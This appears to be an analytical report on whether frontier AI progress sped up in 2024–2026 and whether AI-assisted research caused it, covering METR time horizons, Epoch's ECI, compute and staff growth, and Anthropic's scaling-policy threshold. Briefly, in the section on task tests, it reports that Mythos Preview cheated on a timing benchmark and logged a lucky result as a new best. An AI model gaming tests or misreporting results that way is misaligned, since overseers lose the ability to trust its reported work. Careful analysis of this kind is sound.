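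Research automation is unlikely to be the main cause of the 2024 bend. Developers must have done much of the research behind the spring 2024 models in the previous year, when the best model they could use was GPT-4, which had a time horizon of about five minutes. Suppose that λ and β both equal 1 in the growth model, and that training compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x. Uplift would then have had to grow about tenfold a year to make the total slope 1.85 times as steep. Nothing about GPT-4 suggests that it could have increased uplift that quickly.

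The slope of the frontier can therefore nearly double without much help from AI, though the effect of reasoning models may fade. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets. A developer that spends 1% of its budget on reinforcement learning can increase that spending tenfold without much effect on anything else. Once the share is 50%, spending on reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the whole budget.

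### Has the frontier bent again?

METR's slope ratio of 1.9 for Anthropic measures a second acceleration. Mowshowitz explains in his summary that METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when the worldwide frontier was already rising at its new, faster rate.

The worldwide ECI shows no bend of that size. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Epoch AI sets the scale so that GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The frontier therefore rose 16 points in the 13 months to Astra's release in September 2026, or about 15 points a year. The table compares Astra's score with the scores that different slopes would have produced if GPT-5 had been exactly on trend.

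| Slope after GPT-5 | Best score expected in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stays at 15.5 points a year | 167 |
| 1.2 times as steep from October 2025 | 169 |
| Keeps rising, on a quadratic curve through the slopes before and after 2024 | 171 |
| 1.9 times as steep from October 2025 | 179 |
| **Actual score of GPT-6 Astra** | **166** |

Ordinary errors in the scores are too small to explain a gap of 13 points, so the public frontier almost certainly did not become 1.9 times as steep in October 2025. A smaller acceleration is harder to rule out, because the first three predictions are only four points apart. A larger acceleration that began in the summer of 2026 is also hard to rule out, because it would have had little time to show in the data.

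Estimates for Claude Mythos in the spring showed much the same pattern. Todd cites outside estimates of about 161 on the ECI, close to the 160 that an unchanged slope would predict. He says 161 is probably slightly too high because of a scaling error. On Anthropic's own index, the model seemed to represent about six months of progress in two. Todd thinks the most plausible explanations are a fluke or an unusually large training run.

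OpenAI has reported a slightly steeper slope than Epoch AI. Frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The news report compares this with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is about 1.2 times Epoch AI's, but the two cover different periods and come from different versions of the index.

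A company that starts behind can accelerate without changing the slope of the worldwide frontier. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was four points behind Gemini 3 Pro on the ECI, and by September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 was only two points behind Astra. Anthropic's public models gained about 14 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, then about 18 points a year up to Fable 5.1. The slope increased by a factor of only 1.3, and this estimate depends on a few scores with wide error bars. The estimate also leaves out Anthropic's unreleased models, which can't affect the public frontier until they are released.

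AI may have contributed to progress even if the slope didn't change. If the gains from reinforcement learning were fading, something else must have made up the difference, and AI assistance is one of several possibilities. Mowshowitz finds that OpenAI's pre-training losses began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and improved a great deal by GPT-6.2. We can't tell from the ECI whether AI contributed to those improvements.

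### What time horizons can still measure

Time horizons stayed close to their post-2024 trend until early 2026. Timothy Lee puts GPT-5's time horizon at three hours in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6's at 12 hours in February 2026. That is two doublings in six months, which matches METR's estimated doubling time of 89 days, although the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was very wide.

Since then, METR has been running out of hard tasks to test models on. In the January 2026 version, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a skilled person eight hours or longer, and Todd gives the longest as 30 hours. With so few long tasks, the results depend more on how METR analyses them. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had shortened recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. A 20% cut at the end of two years of growth would lengthen an 89-day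 doubling time only to about 93 days, but it would matter much more when comparing two models released a few months apart. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some models entirely, which leaves gaps in the series.

Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Claude Mythos came close to exhausting METR's tasks only at the 50% success rate, with plenty of headroom at 80% or 95%. Todd had predicted that Mythos would have an 80% time horizon of about six hours if it was as far ahead of trend as Anthropic's index suggested. Naam puts the result at four hours. That is below the prediction but still about four times the one hour that Todd gives for Opus 4.6, which suggests a real advance, though the evidence comes from one model. The headroom at 80% won't last long either if the time horizon doubles every four months, because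 it would then go from four hours to 16 in eight months.

METR's latest update adds harder tasks and evaluates public models on a different kind of ability, the kind relevant to AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

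These results limit what we could infer about research automation from a steeper time-horizon curve. A developer needs both to run well-defined experiments, which is fairly easy to check, and to choose research directions, which is not. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a separate test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

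## Whether more researchers, more compute or benchmark-focused training explain faster progress

One way to estimate how much AI has sped up research is to measure how fast the other inputs grew, calculate how much progress that growth should have produced, and attribute the remainder to AI. Steady growth in researchers and compute only sustains the existing rate of progress, so either can explain a lasting increase in that rate only if it began to grow faster.

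### Headcounts and talent

OpenAI's workforce has grown quickly, but with no clear acceleration. According to The Information, it rose from 375 in February 2023 to 770 later that year. *OpenAI Plans to Nearly Double Staff to 8,000* (dearhueman, 2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting, puts it at about 4,500 in March 2026, with a plan to reach roughly 8,000 by the end of the year. Growth over each of the three intervals was a little over 2x a year. Whitfill and colleagues use a lower rate of 1.6x, from Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI cautions that staff numbers are published only sporadically and may be months old when they appear, so a modest change in hiring could go unnoticed.

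Anthropic grew about 3.5x in 2023, from 85 to 300 employees. At that rate, it would have had about 3,700 employees at the end of 2025 and 13,000 at the end of 2026. Such growth is harder to sustain in a larger company, though Anthropic's rising revenue could have paid for a burst of hiring in 2026.

Total headcount is also a poor measure of research staff. Epoch AI analysed job postings at OpenAI and Anthropic and found that sales and related work was the largest category at both companies and had grown sharply over the previous year. Postings only show which roles a company wants to fill, and one posting may lead to ten hires or none, but they suggest that research teams have grown more slowly than the companies as a whole.

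Headcounts also miss differences in talent. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, explained several decades of AI progress using computing power and the number of people in relevant occupations, counting every worker equally. They defended this partly by pointing out that pay in those occupations had kept a constant premium over average wages since 1970. That defence is weaker for today's leading researchers, some of whom were offered enormous pay packages by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If a few people are responsible for much of a company's progress, hiring them could speed up its progress while barely changing its headcount. But if they come from another leading company, that company loses their talent, so talent explains faster progress at one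 company better than faster progress at the worldwide frontier.

A company can also move its existing staff onto one line of work. If it raises the share of its researchers working on coding agents from 30% to 60%, the labour on that work doubles without new hires, but it can't double that way again. Concentrating staff therefore produces a jump in one area and probably slows progress in others.

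### Training compute

The training compute of frontier models has grown 4–5x a year, but Epoch AI has little data on closed models released after early 2025. Compute figures are therefore missing for most of the period in which Anthropic's progress sped up.

OpenAI's total computing power is easier to follow because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, which is growth of roughly 4x a year. In May 2026, Epoch AI considered another year of about 4x growth likely for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Its *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, more slowly than during a surge in 2023. None of these series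 speeds up in a way that would explain a bend in late 2025.

Longer training runs may soon stop contributing to growth in training compute. The length of frontier training runs has increased about 1.4x a year since 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months probably don't make economic sense, because a developer could start later with better chips and methods. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. They would then have to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

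A single unusually large run could still cause a jump. Todd noted that Claude Mythos cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggested a model about five times larger. Training it on the same amount of data would take five times the compute, or 25 times if the data grew in proportion. The price is weak evidence of either increase, because a company with too few chips can also charge more for a model that customers want. METR, which saw Anthropic's private figures, was confident that faster scaling of training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic.

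### Experiment compute

METR's statement covers training compute, which is only a small part of the compute a company uses for research. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about 10% of that went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed their research budgets. Final runs took 12% of the budget at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, with wide error bars.

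These figures are shares of spending. Experiments probably make up a smaller share of computing operations than of spending, because they waste more chip time than final training runs on failed jobs, debugging and waiting.

If a company uses 10% of its compute budget for the final training run and 90% for everything else, it could triple the size of that run by cutting everything else by 22%. It can therefore do a very large run occasionally. But giving the whole final-run budget to experiments would increase them by only 11%. A large rise in experiment compute has to come from a bigger total budget or from chips previously used to serve customers.

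Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It gives a growth rate of 4x a year, compared with 3x at OpenAI. Recent growth looks faster. Earlier reports put Anthropic's spending at about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6 billion in the second, and going from $3 billion to $10 billion in two quarters is a rate of about 11x a year.

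It is unclear how much of that increase went to research. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so serving customers must have used much of the new compute. Its accounts also include compute that its cloud partners use to run Claude for their own customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI's accounts left out the equivalent compute until 2026. This difference makes the two companies' spending hard to compare.

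Growth in compute depends on chip prices as well as spending. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, spending 4x as much as the year before buys 5.2x the compute. But the price of renting chips rose about 30% in early 2026, and if that increase held for a year, the same spending would buy only 3.1x.

This surge in spending came in the spring and summer of 2026, too late to help develop Mythos, but it could have contributed to the unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Experiment compute is therefore a plausible explanation for part of the later acceleration, but it is unlikely to explain how the acceleration started.

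### Training for tasks that benchmarks can check

Progress on an index can also speed up because developers concentrate on the kinds of tasks it includes. Coding and mathematics suit reinforcement learning because a computer can run a program's tests or check an answer against the correct one thousands of times without a human judge. Grading a research plan requires an expert or another model, and the model in training may learn to get higher grades without making better plans.

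Developers have spent a lot of money on practice tasks of this kind. Epoch AI includes them in the two leading companies' data costs and reports that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion.

Suppose half the benchmarks in an index have checkable answers and half require judgement, and models have been gaining 10 points a year on both. Developers then focus on the checkable half, and gains there rise to 28 points a year while gains on the other half stay at 10. If the index is a simple average, it now rises 19 points a year, a slope ratio of 1.9, even though half the abilities it measures are improving no faster than before. The ECI and AECI aren't simple averages, but a shift of this kind would affect them in much the same way.

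Time horizons have a similar weakness. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay about METR's earlier set of tasks, counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's time horizon considerably. The essay also argues that companies have commercial reasons to train on the same kinds of task, though it doesn't accuse them of training for METR's chart. The chart may therefore exaggerate progress on other kinds of task.

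The choice of tests also affects how current models compare. According to Epoch AI, Claude Fable 5.1 scores two points below GPT-6 Astra on the general ECI but three points above it on the version that covers only software engineering. That five-point swing equals about four months of progress at the frontier's recent rate.

There is little evidence from tasks outside this training. WeirdML V2, the only measure that showed no acceleration in Epoch AI's April study, also has checkable answers. Its result suggests at most that some gains depend on the exact conditions in which models practise, and its short record makes even that uncertain. METR found that models are poor at designing evaluations, but they could still be improving quickly at it.

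Developers were already using benchmark-focused training before October 2025, so much of its effect is included in the old slope that METR used for comparison. This training would have to have intensified after that date to explain a second bend. The increase could be partly a result of research automation if AI systems were writing the practice tasks and the programs that grade them.

### Todd's check of several indicators

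In May 2026, Todd looked for an acceleration in benchmarks, revenue, researchers' productivity and compute prices. Mythos had appeared further ahead of trend on Anthropic's index than on the ECI, but a commenter pointed out that the ECI estimate was converted from Anthropic's data, so the two results didn't come from separate sets of tests.

Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8x in early 2026. He warns that the combined growth rate could rise even if neither company grew faster than before. OpenAI had been growing 3–4x a year and Anthropic 10x, so the combined rate would rise as Anthropic's share of the revenue increased.

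A rough calculation suggests that this can't explain all of the acceleration. The two companies began 2026 with about $30 billion in annualised revenue, including Anthropic's $9 billion. If each had kept its old growth rate, the total would have grown 5x to 6x over the year. Their actual annualised revenue had reached $105 billion by August, and Epoch AI (2026) puts the annualised growth rate at 7.5x, so at least one company's growth must have sped up.

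Revenue growth is evidence against the view that recent progress exists only on benchmarks, since customers don't pay for test scores. It is weaker evidence against the view that progress has been narrow, because demand has grown especially fast for coding and for agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Revenue also depends on prices, sales staff and the supply of chips.

Todd reasoned that better software makes each chip more valuable, which affects compute prices. An H100 rented for about $2 an hour and could run roughly ten GPT-5-level workers. If AI became as capable as a human remote worker while chips remained scarce, he thought the rental price could approach a typical American white-collar wage of about $50 an hour. Rental prices had historically fallen about 30% a year, but they had risen 30% in the previous four months. Epoch AI attributes the tight supply mainly to OpenAI and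 Anthropic buying more compute. The increase therefore shows that demand grew faster than supply, which could happen whether or not AI was speeding up research.

Todd preferred an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that AI made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive. Todd calculated that this would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2x, because research also needs compute. *My picture of the present in AI* uses the same 1.6x figure for engineering work and estimates an overall speedup of about 1.15x. Todd concluded that there were signs of an acceleration led by Anthropic, but that it was too early to be sure. Todd also thought AI assistance was probably too weak to have produced Mythos's lead.

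### A worked decomposition

Whitfill and colleagues provide a formula that can combine these inputs:

slope of effective compute = c + r × [(1 − w) × e + w × l]

Here c, e and l are the growth rates of training compute, experiment compute and research labour, in orders of magnitude per year. The weight w is labour's share of research input, and r is the returns to research. Training compute counts in full because it raises effective compute directly, while the other two inputs raise it by improving methods. The formula describes the slope after efficiency growth has had time to adjust.

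Whitfill and colleagues take w = 0.67 and r = 0.95 from estimates for OpenAI. Suppose also that both kinds of compute previously grew 4x a year and research staff grew 1.6x a year.

| Input | Growth per year | Weight | Contribution to the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4x | 1 | 0.60 |
| Experiment compute | 4x | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Research staff | 1.6x | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| **Total** | 8.3x | – | **0.92** |

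Under these assumptions, compute accounts for 86% of the old slope. If the index becomes 1.9 times as steep, as METR found at Anthropic, and each index point still represents the same multiple of effective compute, the slope rises by 0.83. If every input kept growing at its old rate, the inputs explain none of this increase, and AI could account for at most all of it.

The next table shows how this residual changes if one of the measurements for the recent period is wrong. The last column gives the yearly growth in uplift that would produce the residual if AI's only effect were to multiply research labour.

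| Correction to the recent period | Residual | Required growth in uplift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 20x a year |
| Experiment compute grew 8x, not 4x | 0.73 | 14x |
| Research staff grew 3.2x, not 1.6x | 0.64 | 10x |
| Training compute grew 8x, not 4x | 0.53 | 7x |
| The true slope ratio was 1.5, not 1.9 | 0.46 | 5x |
| Training compute grew 8x and the true ratio was 1.5 | 0.16 | 1.8x |

Hiring alone can't plausibly explain the increase, since research staff would have to grow 32x a year. An error in training compute affects the estimate about three times as much as an equal error in experiment compute. For Anthropic, METR's access to private records makes a large error in training compute unlikely, so the biggest risk to the estimate is that the index exaggerates the increase. If the true ratio were 1.5 instead of 1.9, the residual would shrink by almost half.

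The residual also looks too large for the AI assistance reported in the spring of 2026 to explain. If uplift had gone from nothing to Greenblatt's 1.6x within a year, it would have added 0.13 to the slope. The 4x that Anthropic's staff reported would have added 0.38, still less than half of 0.83. Either uplift kept growing quickly through the summer and autumn, or something else contributed.

These comparisons depend on the weight given to labour, and researchers disagree about what it should be. Douglas and Verstyuk give labour 0.8 and computing power 0.2, based on how American research organisations divide their income between pay and capital. With a weight of 0.2, computing power that doubles every two years doubles output only every ten years, which is about how fast papers and patents have grown. If labour's weight is 0.8, uplift would have to grow 11x a year to explain the full increase.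 If it is one-third, uplift would have to grow about 950x a year, which is not credible. If labour matters that little, AI must also be making experiments more productive, or something other than AI caused much of the bend.

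## Anthropic's own tests for acceleration

Anthropic has benchmark scores and research records that outsiders can only estimate. Under its safety policy, a doubling in the pace of AI progress is a warning sign if AI is plausibly the cause. Since April 2026, the company has looked for such a doubling by measuring the slope of the AECI, its internal version of the ECI.

### What counts as dramatic acceleration

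Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for automated research, because faster AI research could quickly lead to the other dangers the policy covers. Anthropic's models cross the threshold if they can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress "for reasons that likely relate to the automation of AI R&D".

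Anthropic counts an acceleration as dramatic only if it observes or expects "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". It must also be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", rather than to more staff, more compute or higher general productivity, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further. Plausibility is a fairly low bar, since Anthropic doesn't need proof that AI was the cause.

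To meet the policy's test, progress has to be both twice as fast as Anthropic would expect and twice as fast as the fastest "extended progress" it has seen "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". Extended means lasting at least three model generations. The policy gives no dates for this baseline, but comparing against the fastest extended period prevents a slow year from serving as the baseline, as the year after GPT-4 partly did in Epoch AI's analysis of 2024.

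Doubling the rate of progress means doubling the slope of effective compute on a logarithmic scale. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3x a year, so effective compute grows 9x a year. Doubling that rate would mean growth of 81x a year. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

If a model crosses the threshold and Anthropic publishes a heavily redacted report on its risks, the company must give outside reviewers a nearly complete version. If it also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it commits to delaying development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

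Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025, it separated the automation of entry-level research from a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling. It changed the definition again on 2 April 2026, five days before it published the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview.

The latest revision, in July 2026, addressed the possibility that AI is speeding up research while other sources of progress slow. Suppose effective compute grows 15x a year, but would grow only about 4x without AI. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, yet the trend is still a straight line. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the two effects might keep cancelling out. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

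That possibility also weakens the test. In April, Anthropic had argued that if overall progress showed no acceleration, it could be reasonably sure AI was not accelerating progress. In the example above, that conclusion would be wrong.

### From task tests to judgement

Anthropic used to rule out dramatic acceleration by giving models a set of automated research tasks. It reasoned that a model that failed them could not contribute much to research. Mythos Preview and the models just before it passed almost all of them. One task is to speed up a piece of low-level code for AI chips. Anthropic treats a 300x speedup as equivalent to 40 hours of skilled human work, and Mythos Preview achieved 399x. The model also found new ways to cheat, such as moving computation outside the timed part of the program, and Anthropic excluded the invalid runs.

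Because these tests are saturated, the company relies mainly on experience of using its models to decide whether they could replace researchers. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, makes that judgement by talking to staff and observing their work. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that both numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the question with the respondents.

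Some of Mythos Preview's failures suggest why Anthropic thought it a poor substitute for a researcher. After one optimisation task, it ran about 160 more experiments, many of them on identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best result. But in an outside test, it rediscovered four of the five key insights from an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to work out, implement and test what Mythos Preview found.

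By September, Anthropic had built a test called CoBench from problems its engineers had solved. The model being tested gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from before the problem was solved, and has to identify the cause. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%. It counts the performance of its September model, Claude Mythos 5.1, as evidence that the model could not fully replace them.

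### Two lines through a few models

Anthropic uses the slope test to check for the other way of crossing the threshold. It takes each model's highest AECI score across settings and keeps only the models that advance the company's frontier. It then fits two lines, as Epoch AI did for the public ECI, but chooses the breakpoint itself instead of searching for the best-fitting date. For Mythos Preview, it calculated the slope ratio with the breakpoint at each of the three preceding models in turn.

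The slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the Mythos results, reports that the lowest figure comes from putting the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, where the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year.

A single high score can produce this whole range. A commenter on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 scored about 1.0 point above it, within the margin of error, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above it.

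If the score is J points above a line with slope s, and the breakpoint is t years earlier, the slope between them is s + J/t. The slope ratio is therefore:

slope ratio = 1 + J/(s × t)

The table is based on Anthropic's figures of 5.8 for J and 13.6 for s, and on the assumption that the model at the breakpoint was exactly on the line.

| Time from breakpoint to Mythos Preview | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
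| 2 months | 3.6 |
| 4.5 months | 2.1 |
| 9 months | 1.6 |
| 12 months | 1.4 |
| 24 months | 1.2 |

The first two rows roughly match breakpoints at Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5. The ratios differ somewhat from the published ones because Anthropic's earlier slope also changes with the breakpoint. But the pattern is the same, so a ratio of 3 or 4 reflects how recent the breakpoint is more than the size of the acceleration.

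Errors in the score also matter more over short periods. Anthropic later gave Mythos Preview a score of 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. If the true score were at the bottom of that interval, the slope ratio would fall by about 1.2 for a two-month window and about 0.5 for a 4.5-month window. Anthropic calculates these intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of its benchmarks, so the intervals don't reflect any bias that all the benchmarks share.

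Another weakness is that Anthropic introduced the test in the same document that reported the unusual result. A high score draws attention to the period just before it, and placing a breakpoint there makes the slope look steep. Anthropic partly addressed this by refitting the index at each past release date, using only data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. It also removed groups of benchmarks and models to check that the ratio was fairly stable. It still concluded that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method.

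Whether Anthropic's progress had doubled also depends on which of two similar baselines the company uses. Doubling a slope of 13.6 points a year gives 27.2, and doubling 15.5 gives 31. The rate of 28.8 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5 falls between them.

### Why Anthropic ruled out AI as the main cause

In April, Anthropic accepted that its capability curve had bent upwards but denied that AI had doubled its rate of progress. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the researchers behind the advances. Anthropic reported that they had worked without significant help from the models available at the time, and called the gains it could identify "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". It did not describe the advances publicly because the details were commercially sensitive, but it gave outside reviewers more information.

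Anthropic also pointed out that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects work done with earlier models, so any effect of Mythos Preview on research would show up only in its successors. This is a good reason not to credit Mythos Preview with the bend, but it doesn't rule out help from its predecessors.

Anthropic's technical staff reported an average productivity uplift of about 4x from Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimated that this would speed up overall progress by less than 2x, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. It also estimated that reaching 2x would take an uplift roughly ten times larger.

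Anthropic did not publish the calculation, but those two figures imply that progress responds weakly to labour. If the speedup is the uplift raised to a fixed power, and a 40x uplift gives a 2x speedup, the power is about 0.19. A 4x uplift would then speed up progress by only 1.3x. Todd's estimate that a 1.6x uplift gives a 1.2x speedup implies a power of about 0.39. With that power, a 4x uplift would give a 1.7x speedup, and a 6x uplift would double the pace of progress. So Anthropic's large margin depends on an assumption about bottlenecks that outsiders can't check and researchers disagree about.

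Anthropic investigated several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. It found that each contribution was real but was either smaller than it had first seemed or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that it had followed up only on positive claims, which could bias the result.

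### How much interviews can establish

Interviews can show who had an idea and whether a model produced it unaided, but they are much less suited to measuring how much time AI saved. Suppose a researcher thinks of a new training method alone, but Claude writes the code for the experiments and halves the time needed to confirm that the method works. Everyone involved could honestly call the advance human research, even though the method would have reached a finished model later without AI.

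Asking about identified advances also misses progress that no one can trace to a particular advance. In the growth models, automation tends to produce many small improvements faster. An employee may remember one big idea but forget the dozens of bugs Claude fixed or the failed experiments it ended early. Anthropic's phrase "the gains we can identify" doesn't specify how much of the jump those gains explain.

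People are also poor at estimating how much AI helps them. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. METR later suspected that the 4x uplift staff reported was too high. Such an error would make Anthropic's case stronger, but it would also show that sincere staff reports can be quite inaccurate.

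The timing provides some support that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Mythos Preview appeared only two months after Opus 4.6, so researchers must have done much of the work with Opus 4.5 or older models. But Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of almost five hours, about 50 times that of GPT-4, the model available when developers were preparing the models behind the 2024 bend. AI assistance is therefore harder to dismiss as a cause this time.

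The interviews make it unlikely that AI systems invented the methods behind Mythos Preview, but they don't rule out that AI sped up the development of those methods by, say, 20% or 30%. A speedup of that size would be well below Anthropic's threshold but would still partly explain why progress accelerated.

### A jump or a faster trend

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Mythos Preview was the start of a faster trend instead of a temporary boost. The title refers to the model's progress in the two months after Opus 4.6. Anthropic's figures for the old trend give a slightly smaller gain of roughly seven months, if Opus 4.6 was on the trend line. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, which equals about five months of progress at 13.6 points a year, in addition to the two months that had passed.

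A larger model could have caused a temporary boost. The price of Mythos Preview suggested that it was unusually large, but METR's confidence about training compute is evidence against size being the full explanation. Anthropic attributes the gain to specific human advances, which is also compatible with a one-time jump.

Later models provide a better test for acceleration than Opus 4.7, which followed Mythos Preview by less than two months, so Mythos had little time to contribute to the research behind it. Opus 4.7 also belongs to a smaller, cheaper line of models than Mythos. A commenter on the essay argued that Opus 4.7 had already settled the question, since it stayed on the old trend even though Mythos Preview existed. The essay's author called this a good point and explained that most of the text predated Opus 4.7.

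The table compares their AECI scores with two predictions that start from Mythos Preview's score of 158.9. In one, progress returns to 13.6 points a year after the jump, and in the other it continues at 28.8 points a year. Anthropic refits the index with each new model, which lowered Claude Mythos 5's score by 1.8 points between June and September. The predictions for Mythos 5.1 therefore assume that Mythos Preview's score fell by the same amount.

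| Model | Predicted at the old slope | Predicted at the faster slope | Reported score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | 161 | 164 | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 163 | 167 | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | 163 | 169 | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 |

All three scores are close to what the old slope predicts. In the system card for Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5, Anthropic described the old trend line as "simply shifted up" by the Mythos Preview jump. It argued that if gains from AI were compounding, Mythos 5 should have moved further above the line. In September, Anthropic made the stronger claim that the jump was "a one-time event".

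The data favour that reading but don't prove it. Each prediction from the faster slope is inside or at the edge of the model's interval, so no single score rules out that slope. The three scores also aren't independent evidence, because they share a starting point and most of their benchmarks. In June, Anthropic called the result "inconsistent" with compounding acceleration, which was too strong a claim with only two months of data.

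Opus 5's score makes it less clear that size alone caused the jump. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had stayed on the old trend, as one would expect of smaller models, but Opus 5 matched Mythos 5. Better methods could have reached the Opus models, or Anthropic could have trained Opus 5 partly on a Mythos model's outputs. Anthropic considered the evidence inconclusive. It also excluded Opus 5 from the slope calculation as a non-frontier model, because its score, though nominally the highest Anthropic had measured, was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. By September, Anthropic was calling Opus 5 its previous frontier model.

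If the acceleration were a one-time jump, the slope ratio should fall as the breakpoint moves further into the past, as in the earlier table. An isolated jump of 5.8 points would leave a ratio of only about 1.4 after a year, but METR estimated 1.9 for a period of about that length. By the same rough arithmetic, a ratio of 1.9 requires Anthropic's models to be about 12 points above the old line, twice Mythos Preview's lead. If METR's estimate is right, the April jump can't explain all of the acceleration.

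### How the wording on AI's share changed

Between April and September, Anthropic consistently concluded that its models had not crossed the threshold, but it attributed more and more of its own progress to AI.

| Date in 2026 | Document | AI's contribution, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| April | System card for Mythos Preview | Identified gains came from human research |
| June | System card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A meaningful acceleration, "well short of" a sustained doubling |
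| July | System card for Opus 5 | A meaningful acceleration, "short of" a sustained doubling |
| August | Risk Report | Research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI |
| September | System card for Mythos 5.1 | "A key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress" |

The June and July statements refer to internal measures that combine productivity estimates with records of how staff use AI. Anthropic has published only a few of these measures, such as the eightfold increase in code per engineer reported in *When AI builds itself*. It thinks that figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In both months, it found that the acceleration was concentrated in engineering, not in research judgement. Anthropic dropped the word "well" in July, which may reflect a higher estimate or just an edit. It reported at the time that its measures showed no sudden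 change with Opus 5.

The August Risk Report was a clearer change. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company reported early signs of accelerating research and wrote that Claude was producing a "large majority" of the code merged into its main codebases. Anthropic still assessed the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than in previous reports, because of these early signs and because its most concrete tests had saturated.

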